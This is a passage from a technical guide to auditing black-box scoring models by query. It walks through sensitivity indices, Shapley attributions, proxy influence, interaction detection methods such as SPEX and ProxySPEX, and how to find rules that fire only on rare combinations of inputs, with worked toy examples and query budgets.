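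| Changing one input at a time | Effect on one person's score | n + 1 | 316 |
| Morris screening, r = 10 repetitions | Typical size of an effect, and how much it varies | r(n + 1) | 3,160 |
| Shuffling, N = 1,000 people | Change in accuracy or scores when an input is scrambled | N(n + 1) | 316,000 |
| Sobol indices, N = 1,000 | Share of the variation in scores | N(n + 2) | 317,000 |
| Partial dependence, 10 values and 1,000 people | Average score at each value of an input | 10,000 per input | 3,150,000 |

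### Screening out the inputs that do little

An auditor can test inputs one at a time by querying the system with one person's record, changing the first input, querying again, restoring that input, and moving on to the next. The results hold only for that person, because an input's effect can depend on the values of the others. In the toy model f = x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂, raising x₁ by 1 raises f by 1 when x₂ = 0 and by 3 when x₂ = 1.

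The Morris method repeats this procedure from r random starting points. Each repetition gives one "elementary effect" for input j:

E_j = [f(x with input j raised by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

The auditor then computes two numbers for each input. The first, μ*, is the average size of its elementary effects, ignoring their signs. *The Uranie platform* (2018) warns that if the signs were kept, the effects of an important input that raises some outputs and lowers others could average to almost zero. The second, σ, is the standard deviation of the effects, with their signs kept. In the toy model, if x₂ is 0 at half of the starting points, x₁ has a μ* of 2 and a σ of 1. A large σ means the effect varies, but the auditor can't tell from it whether the input has a curved effect or interacts with another input.

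*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) demonstrates the method on a flood model with eight inputs. Five repetitions took 45 runs and showed that three inputs, including the river's length and width, had almost no influence. For the height of the overflow, the σ values were so small that the effects looked purely additive. For the cost of the dyke, which jumps when the river overflows, several of the same inputs had large σ values. A decision threshold in a credit or welfare system can also produce large σ values.

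Screening can miss an input that matters only for a few people. If an input affects the score at one starting point in 25, ten repetitions will miss it about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Fifty repetitions, or 15,800 queries for 315 inputs, reduce that chance to about 13%. Morris used three or four repetitions, according to *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), while later authors have discussed 10 to 50. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a variant that saves queries by adding repetitions only for inputs that seem unimportant, since an auditor might wrongly discard those.

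The textbook version picks its starting points from a regular grid, but with 315 inputs, nearly every point on the grid describes a person who could not exist. An auditor who has real records can start from those instead, using the same number of queries. If the operator allows fewer queries than there are inputs, the auditor can change a whole block of inputs at once and split up only the blocks that change the output, although opposite effects within a block may cancel out.

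### Measuring how much each input contributes

For the inputs that survive screening, Sobol indices give a share of the variance in the output Y:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

The numerator measures how much the average output differs between values of input i. In the toy model, with all four combinations equally common, the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 4 have a variance of 2.25. The average output is 0.5 when x₁ = 0 and 2.5 when x₁ = 1, and those two averages have a variance of 1, so S₁ = 1/2.25, or 44%. The other input also accounts for 44%, and the interaction for the remaining 11%. An input's total index is its S_i plus the share from every interaction it takes part in, which is 56% for each input here. An auditor who wants to discard an input should check the total index, because an input that affects the output only through interactions has an S_i of zero.

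To estimate these indices, the auditor usually draws two random samples of N cases, A and B. For each input, the auditor copies A, replaces that input's column with the one from B, and queries the system on all N cases in the copy. Including the original samples, this takes N(n + 2) queries for n inputs. If replacing the column hardly changes the outputs, the input's total index is close to zero.

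Iooss and Lemaître estimate that calculating one input's Sobol index with an uncertainty of 10% takes around 10,000 model runs, and halving the error takes four times as many. In *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012), Sobol indices for a model with 12 inputs needed at least 14,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as a Morris analysis. The Morris method often gives a similar answer. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) cites earlier work in which its results agreed well with total Sobol indices. If screening reduces 315 inputs to 30, Sobol indices with N = 1,000 take 32,000 queries instead of 317,000.

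*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) applies the same indices to language models that judged university applications. In Llama 3.1 8B, the applicant's grade average alone accounted for 41% of the variance, the number of recommendation letters for 7%, extracurricular activities for 2% and the university for 1%. These four separate effects add up to about half of the variance, so an auditor who reported only them would leave the other half unexplained.

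A simpler, related method is to shuffle one input's values among the people in a dataset. Measuring the resulting loss of accuracy requires recorded outcomes, but an auditor without them can measure how far the scores move. When the inputs are independent, the average squared change in score is exactly twice the variance that the total Sobol index attributes to the input, so the two methods give the same ranking. When inputs are correlated, both methods create combinations of values that real people are unlikely to have, which distorted the rankings in Hooker and Mentch's simulations.

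A partial dependence plot shows whether an input raises or lowers the output, which none of these importance scores do. It traces the average output across the input's values. Since it takes 10,000 queries per input, an auditor would normally save it for inputs already known to matter. The average curve may not match any one person's, so some individual curves are worth plotting too, which takes no extra queries.

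### Dividing up one person's score

A rejected applicant wants to know what counted in one particular decision. Shapley values, which come from game theory, answer by dividing the difference between that person's score and the average score among the inputs. Such a number is called an attribution, and SHAP is the best-known software for computing it. The calculation starts from the average score and gives the inputs this person's values one after another, recording how much the expected score changes at each step. The size of a step depends on which inputs came before it, so the Shapley value of input j averages over every possible order:

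φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other inputs. v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S have this person's values and the rest come from other people's records. In the toy model, the average output is 1.5. For the case (1, 1), setting either input alone raises the expected output to 2.5, and setting both raises it to 4. Each input contributes 1 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 1.25. The two values add up to 2.5, the difference between this case's output and the average.

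With 315 inputs, there are 2³¹⁴ sets to go through for each input, so software samples them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 500 sets and 100 background records in experiments on small data tables, or about 50,000 model evaluations for each case. For tree models, an auditor with white-box access can use a much faster algorithm.

### Comparing real groups and changing one input

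Suppose a lender's model starts with a default risk of 5%, adds 10 percentage points for renters, and subtracts 2 points for applicants under 30. If 80% of younger applicants rent and 30% of older ones do, the average predicted risk is 11% for younger applicants (5 + 8 − 2) and 8% for older ones (5 + 3). An auditor who compares these averages will find that younger applicants' predicted risk is 3 points higher. If the auditor instead changes only the age input for each applicant, they will find that being under 30 lowers the predicted risk by 2 points.

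Both results are correct. The first describes what happens to younger applicants, including the effect of everything else that differs between the age groups, while the second describes how the model uses age itself. In US law, the first is relevant to disparate impact and the second to disparate treatment, meaning the direct use of a protected characteristic in a decision. The two results can differ whenever the input is correlated with others that the model uses, and they can even have opposite signs, as in this example. If an auditor reports only that "age matters", readers have to guess which result the auditor means.

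### Influence through proxies

An input has direct influence if changing it alone changes the output. It has indirect influence if the model uses proxies, which are other inputs that carry information about it. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, give the example of redlining. Lenders left race out of their decisions but used the applicant's zip code, which carries much of the same information in a segregated city, so changing only the race on an application would have had no effect.

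Proxies also explain why deleting an input often achieves little. If two inputs always have the same value, a model retrained without one of them can put all the weight on the other and make identical predictions. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) saw something similar when they tested companies' recommendations to drop the few inputs that contributed most to racial disparities in credit models. Retraining without those inputs made the models less accurate but not significantly fairer.

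Adler and colleagues measure indirect influence without retraining the model. To remove an input, they adjust all the others until no single one can predict it, then check how much the model's performance drops. Suppose a lender's model accepts anyone who has lived at the same address for at least five years. The records also list which of two groups each applicant belongs to, but the model doesn't use this information.

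| Group | Years at address | Decision | Adjusted years | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Refuse | 3 | Refuse |
| A | 3 | Refuse | 5 | Accept |
| A | 5 | Accept | 7 | Accept |
| B | 5 | Accept | 3 | Refuse |
| B | 7 | Accept | 5 | Accept |
| B | 9 | Accept | 7 | Accept |

The adjustment pairs the lowest value in group A with the lowest in group B and moves both to the midpoint, then does the same for the middle and highest values. (With more than two groups, it uses the median.) The two groups now have identical values, so years at address no longer reveals the group, but applicants keep their order within each group. Two of the six decisions change, so by this measure the group has an indirect influence of 33 percentage points, although its direct influence is zero.

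In a real audit, the procedure adjusts every other input in this way and sorts a numerical input into bins before removing it. Adler and colleagues first measured influence by the loss of accuracy, but this gave noisy rankings on a German credit dataset, where the models were poor. Counting how many predictions stayed the same, as in the table, worked better.

One test of the method used artificial data with three inputs: A, 2A, and −A. The audited decision tree used only A. With an earlier method by Henelius and colleagues, which detects direct influence, scrambling A left 50% of predictions unchanged, no better than chance, while scrambling either of the other inputs left 100% unchanged. With the new method, the figures were 50% for A and 53% for each of the others. On US census data, a decision tree that predicted income barely depended directly on a person's level of education, because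 the data also contained a numerical version of it. For level of education, the old method left 98% of predictions unchanged and the new one left 65%.

Because the procedure adjusts each input separately, it can miss information that only a combination of inputs reveals. Suppose two yes/no inputs always match for members of group A and always differ for members of group B. If each input is "yes" equally often in both groups, neither predicts the group on its own, so the procedure changes nothing, even though the pair identifies the group perfectly. A high score means that the outputs depend on information correlated with the removed input, but that information may be there for a good reason. To find out where it comes from, the auditor can adjust one suspected proxy at a time.

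### How well the tools work on credit models

Blattner and colleagues did their evaluation for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, together with researchers at Stanford. Their report, updated in July 2023, compares tools from seven companies with open-source ones. The team had credit bureau records on more than 600,000 people and used about half for training and the rest for testing. It trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 44 inputs, and gradient-boosted trees and a larger neural network on 652 inputs. The team treated applicants with a predicted default risk above 10% as rejected. For each of 3,000 such applicants, each tool had to name the four inputs most responsible for the rejection.

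Nobody knew the right answers, so the researchers devised two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the rejection, the model should usually reject that applicant too. In the second, they changed the four inputs in the original applicant's favor and checked whether the model would accept. The table shows average results, with the two 652-input models combined.

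| How the four inputs were chosen | Similar applicant accepted, 652 inputs | Accepted after changes, 652 inputs | Similar applicant accepted, logistic regression | Accepted after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive Shapley values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

LIME fits a linear model to the audited model's outputs around one person and uses its weights as attributions. It did well on the second test for the logistic regression, which is linear in log-odds, but was barely better than chance on the large models. Tools that ranked inputs by the absolute size of their Shapley values did worse on the large models than tools that used only positive values. This makes sense because an input with a large negative value helped the applicant and can't be a reason for the rejection.

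Changing the inputs that even the best tools identified was rarely enough to reverse a decision. Blattner and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the models, since each of several hundred inputs has only a small effect. The good tools also often picked different inputs. On the large models, two tools that used positive Shapley values shared an average of only 1.8 of their four inputs. Some of the differences were between near-duplicates, such as different measures of late payment, and sorting the inputs into 14 categories raised the overlap to 2.25. An auditor can avoid some false precision by reporting results for groups of related inputs.

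The evaluation also tested whether tools could find the inputs behind the gap in approvals between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. The researchers measured the gap as a ratio of approval rates, where 1 means no gap, and inferred race from names and addresses. To test an input that a tool named, they reweighted the data so that the groups had the same distribution of that input, then checked whether the ratio improved more than it did with a random input. Tools that combined Shapley values with each input's correlation with race passed 98% of the time. Tools that did not measure an input's importance to the model, including one that looked only for good predictors of race, passed 19% of the time. An input can be a good proxy for race but contribute little to the gap if the model hardly uses it.

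The results of these experiments also depended on whether the test compared groups or changed inputs. For the gradient-boosted trees, equalizing the top three inputs by reweighting raised the approval ratio by 0.24 on average. Changing ten named inputs in the direction that should have helped minority applicants lowered the ratio from 0.63 to 0.51, although the gap in average predicted risk shrank slightly. Reweighting gives some real people more weight, so the group's correlated characteristics all change together, while the other test changes ten inputs and leaves hundreds as they were.

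The study has some limits as a guide for auditors. Its models were less refined than those lenders use, and the researchers had no known answers to check the tools against, so they could only compare the tools with each other and with chance. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary for policymakers, concludes that some tools were reliable but none was best at every task.

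### Where attributions fail

Most of these methods evaluate the model on people who could not exist, such as the pregnant men in Hooker and Mentch's example. One remedy is to draw the missing values only from people who resemble the person in question. The resulting "conditional" Shapley values avoid impossible cases but can credit inputs that the model never uses. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model uses only x₁, knowing either one is enough to predict the output, so each gets half the credit. This split is reasonable for measuring indirect influence but wrong for direct influence, so an auditor has to decide which to measure before choosing a version.

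Correlated inputs also make rankings unstable when the operator retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable Shapley rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. Their remedy is to average the values over at least 25 retrained models and report ties between inputs that the data cannot separate. A lender that has the training data can do this, but an outside auditor usually has a single model and cannot retrain it. A ranking can still be correct for that model, but it may not hold for the next version.

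Bilodeau and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies even to a single fixed model. A Shapley value of zero doesn't imply that an input makes no difference, and a positive value doesn't imply that raising the input raises the score, though people often read the values this way. If income is a model's only input, its Shapley value is the applicant's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. For an applicant whose predicted risk is exactly average, income therefore gets a value of zero, whether the risk falls steeply with income at that point or doesn't change at all. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples with more than one input in which an input relevant to the prediction has a value of exactly zero.

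The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues generalizes this to every attribution method that is "complete" and "linear". Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference from the average, and linear means that in a purely additive model each input gets the value it would have on its own. Shapley values have both properties. Suppose an auditor uses such attributions to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to small changes in an input, such as "rising" and "falling". If the model could be any function from a flexible class, such as neural networks of reasonable size, no decision rule is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof keeps the model's behavior near the person fixed and changes it far away until the attribution takes any chosen value.

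This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on a real model. For a linear model, they give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions in practice by training neural networks on five tables of data and three image collections. They asked whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. In almost all of the experiments, Shapley values answered these questions about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior on inputs close to the person's, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables but not on the images.

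This is compatible with the credit study, in which Shapley values beat LIME on large models, because the two studies tested different things. Blattner and colleagues checked whether four inputs together distinguished a rejected applicant from accepted ones. Shapley values likewise compare an applicant with the rest of the population. Bilodeau and colleagues asked what would happen if one input changed by up to 10% of its range. Shapley values are therefore a sensible way to pick inputs for closer study, but a poor basis for telling an applicant what to change.

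An auditor can answer that second question by querying the model. Bilodeau and colleagues obtained the correct answers for their experiments by making 20 copies of each case with slightly different values of one input and looking at the outputs. Doing this for 315 inputs takes 6,300 queries per person, far fewer than the 50,000 evaluations they used for each set of Shapley values in their experiments on tabular data. These queries vary only one input at a time, so they cannot reveal a change that requires two inputs to move together.

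## Finding combinations of inputs that act together

To find a pair like the two laboratory values in Liu and Yang's simulated hemorrhage patients, an auditor has to vary both inputs. A system with 315 inputs has 49,455 pairs to try.

### Testing every pair

The best-known measure of how strongly two inputs interact is the H statistic, from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It extends the partial dependence plot to two inputs, j and k, so that the average outputs form a surface F_jk instead of a curve. If the inputs don't interact, this surface is just the sum of the two single-input curves, F_j and F_k, once the auditor has shifted all three to average zero. H² is the share of the surface's variation that the sum misses:

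H²_jk = Σ (F_jk − F_j − F_k)² / Σ F_jk²

Both sums run over the people in the data. In the toy model f = x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂, the centered surface has the values −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 2.5. Each curve goes from −1 to 1, so adding the curves gives −2, 0, 0 and 2, which differs from the surface by 0.5 at each point. H² is therefore 1/9, or 0.11, which equals the interaction's share of the variance according to the Sobol indices.

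Computing H for one pair takes up to 2N² model calls for N people, according to the textbook chapter *Feature Interaction*. With 1,000 people, that is up to two million calls per pair and 99 billion for all pairs of 315 inputs. If all the inputs are yes/no, the auditor needs only the four combinations of a pair's values for each person, which takes 4,000 calls per pair but still 198 million for all pairs.

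Larger groups are far harder to find because there are so many more possible groups to check. The number of groups of d inputs among n grows roughly as n^d, so doubling the number of inputs multiplies the number of pairs by about four and the number of triples by about eight. A 315-input system has 402 million groups of four.

Friedman and Popescu avoid computing H for most pairs by searching in stages. They drop the inputs that hardly matter, test whether each remaining input interacts with any other, and compute H only for pairs of inputs that do. In their simulation with 100 inputs, of which eight mattered, none of the other 92 had more than 5% of the importance of those eight. Dropping those 92 leaves 28 pairs to test instead of 4,950. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) tried a similar shortcut, with a different interaction measure, on five interacting pairs hidden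 among up to 200 inputs. Its screening step always ranked all ten interacting inputs in the top 12. With 50 inputs, testing only the pairs among those 12 took 4 seconds instead of 41 and found as many true pairs as the full search, though both searches missed about a quarter of them.

Screening by single-input curves can discard inputs that act only through interactions, because their curves can be flat. Morris screening and total Sobol indices would keep these inputs.

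H can also rank a small interaction above a much larger one, because H² measures the interaction's share of the variance in a pair's surface. Suppose one pair's surface has a variance of 1.1, of which 0.1 comes from the interaction, and another pair's has a variance of 0.0005, of which 0.0004 does. H² is 0.09 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second, although the first interaction is 250 times larger. In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) trained boosted trees on a standard simulated dataset with one true interaction, and the two pairs with the highest H consisted of inputs that had no effect on the outcome.

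The remedy is to rank pairs by the numerator of H² alone. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) compared the two rankings on the same boosted-tree models. On average, the top 15 pairs included 48% of the true interactions when ranked by H² and 88% when ranked by the numerator.

A large interaction in the model may not exist in the world. Gao and Sun check this by training two models on separate halves of the training data and testing whether the second reproduces the interaction found in the first. In French motor insurance data, the second model reproduced 78% of the strongest interaction, between a vehicle's age and its brand, but only 3% of the fifth strongest, between the vehicle's age and the region. An insurer could run this test on its own model, but an outside auditor would need the training data and the learning algorithm.

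Correlated inputs can also produce interactions that Friedman and Popescu call spurious. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal for everyone, a model can use the product x₁·x₂ in place of the curve x₁² with almost no loss of accuracy. H will detect the interaction because the product is in the model, but using the curve instead would make almost no difference for real people.

### Recovering a few large terms from designed queries

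*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for interactions of several orders at once without listing the candidates. It explains a model's output for one case by treating each input as a switch. The model receives the input's actual value when the switch is on and a neutral replacement when it is off. In the experiments, the inputs were mostly words or sentences, and the replacement was a blank marker.

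With n switches there are 2ⁿ possible settings, and the output for every setting can be written as a sum of parity terms. Let s_i be +1 when input i is on and −1 when it is off. For the case (1, 1) of the toy model, with 0 as the replacement value, the sum is:

f = 1.5 + s₁ + s₂ + 0.5·s₁·s₂

This correctly gives 4 with both inputs on, 1 with one on, and 0 with both off. A parity term is a product of switches, so flipping any one of its inputs reverses its sign. There are 2ⁿ possible terms, but SPEX relies on only a few of them being large. It finds the large ones in three steps.

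1. Sort the terms into buckets. The auditor connects each input at random to some of eight master switches and turns an input on when an odd number of its master switches are on. The master switches have 2⁸ = 256 settings, so this takes 256 queries. From the 256 outputs, simple arithmetic gives the total of the terms in each of 256 buckets. Nearly all of the terms are close to zero, so a bucket's total often comes from a single large term.

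2. Identify the term in each bucket. The auditor repeats the 256 queries with a chosen set of inputs flipped. If the bucket's term contains an odd number of the flipped inputs, its total changes sign. Each repetition therefore answers one yes/no question about which inputs the term contains. An error-correcting code determines which sets to flip. Engineers use such codes to work out which few bits of a transmitted message have changed, and the same calculation works out which few of the n inputs belong to a term. For terms of up to t inputs, it needs about t·log₂(n) repetitions.

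3. Separate terms that share a bucket. The auditor does all of this with three different random wirings. Two terms that share a bucket in one wiring will usually be apart in another. Once the method has identified a term, it subtracts that term from the other buckets, which can leave a single large term where there were two.

SPEX needs the number of large terms to be small so that buckets often hold only one of them. With 40 large terms, each has a 14% chance of sharing its bucket with another, and a 0.3% chance of doing so in all three wirings. With 200, those chances rise to 54% and 16%, and the method relies much more on the subtraction. With thousands, almost no bucket would hold exactly one large term. Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail when the output doesn't have this sparse structure.

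They allowed for terms of up to about five inputs, which takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) queries, or 32,000 for 315 inputs and 38,000 for 1,000. The number of queries hardly grows with the number of inputs, whereas listing all groups of five among 1,000 inputs would mean checking about eight trillion groups.

The experiments used three text datasets: movie reviews, questions about several encyclopedia articles, and questions that require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph. Kang and colleagues measured how well the recovered terms reproduced the model's output for 10,000 random switch settings per case. On long texts, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that give each input a single score. For one question, people had marked three of the 128 sentences provided as necessary for the answer. The largest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of those three sentences.

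### Letting boosted trees do the search

Tens of thousands of queries per case is a lot if each query is slow or the operator limits them. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by about a factor of ten, from what they estimated was roughly 20,000 queries for 100 inputs with SPEX. They noticed that when SPEX's interaction term for a group of inputs was among the largest, the terms for smaller groups within it, such as the pairs in a group of three, usually were too. To test this, they took the largest terms for examples from a movie-review task and an image-captioning task, and removed one input at a time from each. The smaller term was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

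Any rule that requires several conditions produces this pattern. If a model adds 1 to the score only when inputs 1 and 2 are both on, the parity terms are:

¼·(1 + s₁)(1 + s₂) = ¼ + ¼·s₁ + ¼·s₂ + ¼·s₁·s₂

The pair term comes with two single-input terms of the same size. Decision trees learn such functions well because a tree can split first on input 1, which helps a little by itself, and then on input 2 within one of the branches.

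ProxySPEX uses random switch settings instead of designed ones. The auditor queries the model with these settings and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's outputs from them. Each leaf of a tree is a rule like the one above, so a short calculation converts the trees exactly into parity terms. In two of the tasks, the largest 200 or so terms were enough to match the trees' accuracy.

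Butler and colleagues tested their method on four text and image datasets with roughly 60 to 512 inputs, using between 2·n·log₂(n) and 8·n·log₂(n) queries per case, where n is the number of inputs. For 315 inputs, that is about 5,200 to 21,000 queries. Their method beat a purely linear fit even with the fewest queries, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. SPEX usually needed more than 8·n·log₂(n) queries to beat the linear fit.

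The shortcut fails when a large interaction has no smaller ones inside it. Suppose a score goes up when exactly one of two documents is missing. Neither document matters on average, so a tree gains nothing by splitting on either one first. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do worse on such functions. *PACE* (2026) showed that the choice of software can matter too. It simulated 80 datasets with 100 inputs in which the outcome was the product of two inputs plus noise, and ranked the inputs by how much they contributed to boosted trees. Both true inputs were in the top ten in 79 datasets with the popular package LightGBM, but in only 4 with XGBoost, which is also popular. An auditor who uses ProxySPEX should therefore test the trees' predictions on switch settings left out of training. If the predictions are poor, the list of interactions isn't reliable.

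*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) develops this approach further as ProxySHAP. This method also trains trees on the queries, but uses them to compute Shapley interactions, which extend Shapley values to groups of inputs. For a pair, the basic quantity is the output with both inputs on, minus the two outputs with only one on, plus the output with both off. In the toy case this is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, whereas the parity coefficient of the same interaction is 0.5.

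ProxySHAP can also use the trees' errors on the queries to correct its estimates. This correction adds noise that grows as n^(k−1) for interactions among k of the n inputs. Thies and colleagues recommend it only when there are fewer than 30 inputs or when the number of queries is much larger than n^(k−1). With 315 inputs, n^(k−1) is 315 for pairs and 99,225 for triples, so a budget of 21,000 queries might be enough for the correction on pairs but not on triples.

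The tests of ProxySHAP are closer to an auditor's work than the earlier ones, because 32 of the 54 datasets were tables of the kind that credit and medical models use. ProxySHAP usually had smaller errors than ProxySPEX, often by a large factor. Many of the models tested were boosted trees, which may favor a method based on trees, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of models.

### From single cases to the whole model

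SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP all explain one case at a time, so an auditor needs additional steps to describe a scoring model as a whole. SPEX and ProxySPEX were also tested almost entirely on language and image models.

The auditor has to choose what "off" means for each input, because an applicant's age can't be blanked out the way a word can. "Off" might mean the value for a typical accepted applicant, so that the interactions describe what separates the applicant being examined from this reference applicant. Any input on which the two agree then drops out. If a rejected applicant and the reference applicant have the same answers to 200 of 315 questions, only 115 inputs remain to be switched, and the query budget of 8·n·log₂(n) falls from 21,000 to 6,300. A different reference applicant can bring out different interactions, so more than one is worth trying. Many of the mixtures of the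 two applicants' answers will describe people who could not exist, a problem that shuffling also has.

The auditor also needs a sample of cases, and explaining 300 of them at 21,000 queries each takes 6.3 million queries. Some cases should be chosen at random, to estimate how common each interaction is, and others should come from near the decision threshold and from groups of particular concern. A random sample of 300 people will probably include someone with a combination of values that 1% of people have, but it has only a 26% chance of including someone with a combination that 0.1% have.

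The results for single cases are then a list of candidates. If the same pair turns up in 40 of 300 cases, the auditor can compute its surface F_jk over a fresh sample of people to measure how large the interaction is across the population and how many decisions depend on it. Testing 50 candidate pairs of yes/no inputs this way on 1,000 people takes 200,000 queries, about a thousandth of the number needed to test every pair.

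| Approach, for 315 inputs | What it covers | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, yes/no inputs, 1,000 people | Population | 198,000,000 |
| Pairs among 30 screened inputs, 1,000 people | Population | 1,740,000 |
| SPEX | One case | 32,000 |
| ProxySPEX | One case | 5,200 to 21,000 |
| ProxySPEX on 300 people, then 50 pairs | Cases, then population | up to 6,500,000 |

Screening is often the better choice for finding pairs of inputs that interact, as the table suggests. The case-by-case methods are more useful when the auditor suspects interactions among three or more inputs, or when so many inputs matter that screening removes few of them.

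### What one number leaves out

Knowing H for an interacting pair doesn't tell an auditor how the two inputs combine. A second toy model, g = 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂, has the outputs 0, 3, 3 and 4. If the four combinations are equally common, its single-input curves go from −1 to 1 and its H² is 1/9, as in the first model. But the first model's output is high only when both inputs are 1, while in the second either input alone raises it almost as much as both. If the inputs were a missed payment and a recent change of address, the two models would treat people with only one of them very differently.

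A score with a plus or minus sign would distinguish these two models, since the inputs reinforce each other in the first and partly replace each other in the second. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, show that signed scores for pairs can fail too. Their example is a function of three yes/no inputs that returns 1 when an odd number of them are "yes". Knowing any two inputs doesn't help predict the output, but knowing all three determines it. Some standard scores give every pair a zero and so miss the interaction. Others, including the Shapley interaction score, divide it among the pairs as values of plus or minus ¼, so an interaction among three inputs looks like weak interactions between pairs.

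They propose describing each input with three numbers instead. All three are calculated from how much the prediction error falls when the model receives the input's real value rather than a random one. This reduction depends on which other inputs the model already has. The smallest reduction is the input's unique contribution. Its redundant contribution, which other inputs could replace, is the reduction when the model has no other inputs minus the smallest reduction. Its synergistic contribution, which requires other inputs, is the largest reduction minus the reduction when the model has no other inputs. In the three-input example, each input has a unique contribution of 0, a redundant contribution of 0 and a synergistic contribution of ½, so its whole contribution depends on the others.

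Aghilar and colleagues say that their proof covers this kind of function and is not a general impossibility result. Few credit or medical scores are likely to depend on whether a count is odd. The three numbers also take a lot of computation, because finding the smallest and largest reductions exactly requires trying every set of other inputs. That took 1,024 sets in their experiment with ten inputs and would be impossible with 315. In practice, it helps to look at the shape of an interaction before describing it.

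For two yes/no inputs, the shape of their interaction is a table of four averages. For inputs with many values, SAILS, a method from Heiß and colleagues, shows how one chosen input interacts with each of the others. It divides that input's range into intervals. For each person, it measures how much the output changes when the input moves from one end of the interval containing that person's value to the other. If the input had no interactions, this change would be the same for everyone in the interval, so any differences must come from the other inputs. SAILS then fits an additive model to the differences, with one curve for each of the other inputs.

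Heiß and colleagues applied this to a boosted-tree model of hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, with solar radiation as the chosen input. The curves for temperature showed extra consumption when radiation and temperature were both low or both high. Plausible explanations are lighting and heating when both are low, and cooling when both are high. A single score would have shown only that radiation and temperature interact.

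SAILS needs only two queries per person for each chosen input, but it needs many people. With 315 inputs, ten intervals and five coefficients per curve, each interval's additive model has 1,571 coefficients, so the auditor would need at least 15,710 records. Screening down to 30 inputs first would lower the minimum to 1,460. The simulations tested SAILS with only nine inputs, so its behavior with hundreds is unknown. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) takes a simpler approach that suits interactions with yes/no inputs. It splits the population into groups within which an input has nearly the same effect on everyone, such as weekdays and weekends in the electricity example, and plots one curve per group.

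### Rules that fire on rare combinations

All of these methods detect interactions that affect many queries. Suppose a system adds 5 to the log-odds of anyone who meets three unusual conditions, and one person in 100,000 does. The rule adds about 0.00025 to the variance of the scores (25 ÷ 100,000). If the total variance is 2, the rule accounts for about 0.01% of it, which is too little to notice in Sobol indices, H, or the R² of any copy of the model. It would still affect about ten people a year in a system that scores a million people annually.

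If a rule applies to 1 in 100,000 cases, the chance that N random cases all miss it is (1 − 1/100,000)^N. This falls to 5% at about 300,000 queries, so an auditor needs that many for a 95% chance of triggering the rule at least once. To notice the rule's effect, the auditor also needs some expectation of what the score should have been.

Once the auditor has one case in which the rule fires, finding the rule's conditions takes only 315 queries, one for each input. The auditor changes each input in turn, and the rule stops firing whenever the changed input is one of its conditions. Nearly all of the queries are therefore spent finding the first case, and there are several ways to reduce that number.

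An auditor who suspects that a rule affects only a particular group can find it with fewer queries by sampling within that group. If the suspicion is right, the number of queries needed falls in proportion to the group's share of the population. For example, a rule that affects one person in 100,000 overall affects one in 4,000 within a group that makes up 4% of the population. A 95% chance of finding at least one affected person then takes about 12,000 queries instead of 300,000.

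An auditor who can invent cases can make rare values common. Suppose the three conditions are yes/no inputs, each independently "yes" for 2% of people. All three hold for about one person in 125,000, but if the auditor sets every yes/no input by a coin flip, they hold in about one query in eight. Software testers use a related idea to cover all small combinations of settings with few tests. For 315 yes/no inputs, the table shows how many coin-flip queries it takes before the expected number of untried combinations falls below one.

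| Conditions in the rule | Possible combinations of inputs and values | Coin-flip queries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 million | 132 |
| 4 | 6.4 billion | 350 |
| 5 | 801 billion | 864 |
| 6 | 83 trillion | 2,035 |

So few queries are enough because each one tests more than five million triples at once. However, an applicant with 315 random answers is very unusual, and the score may already be so extreme that adding another 5 log-odds changes it little. The operator's software might also reject the query. The auditor can instead start from real records and switch on a few rare values in each. This takes more queries, but makes the effect of a rule easier to see because the auditor can compare each new score with the original record's score.

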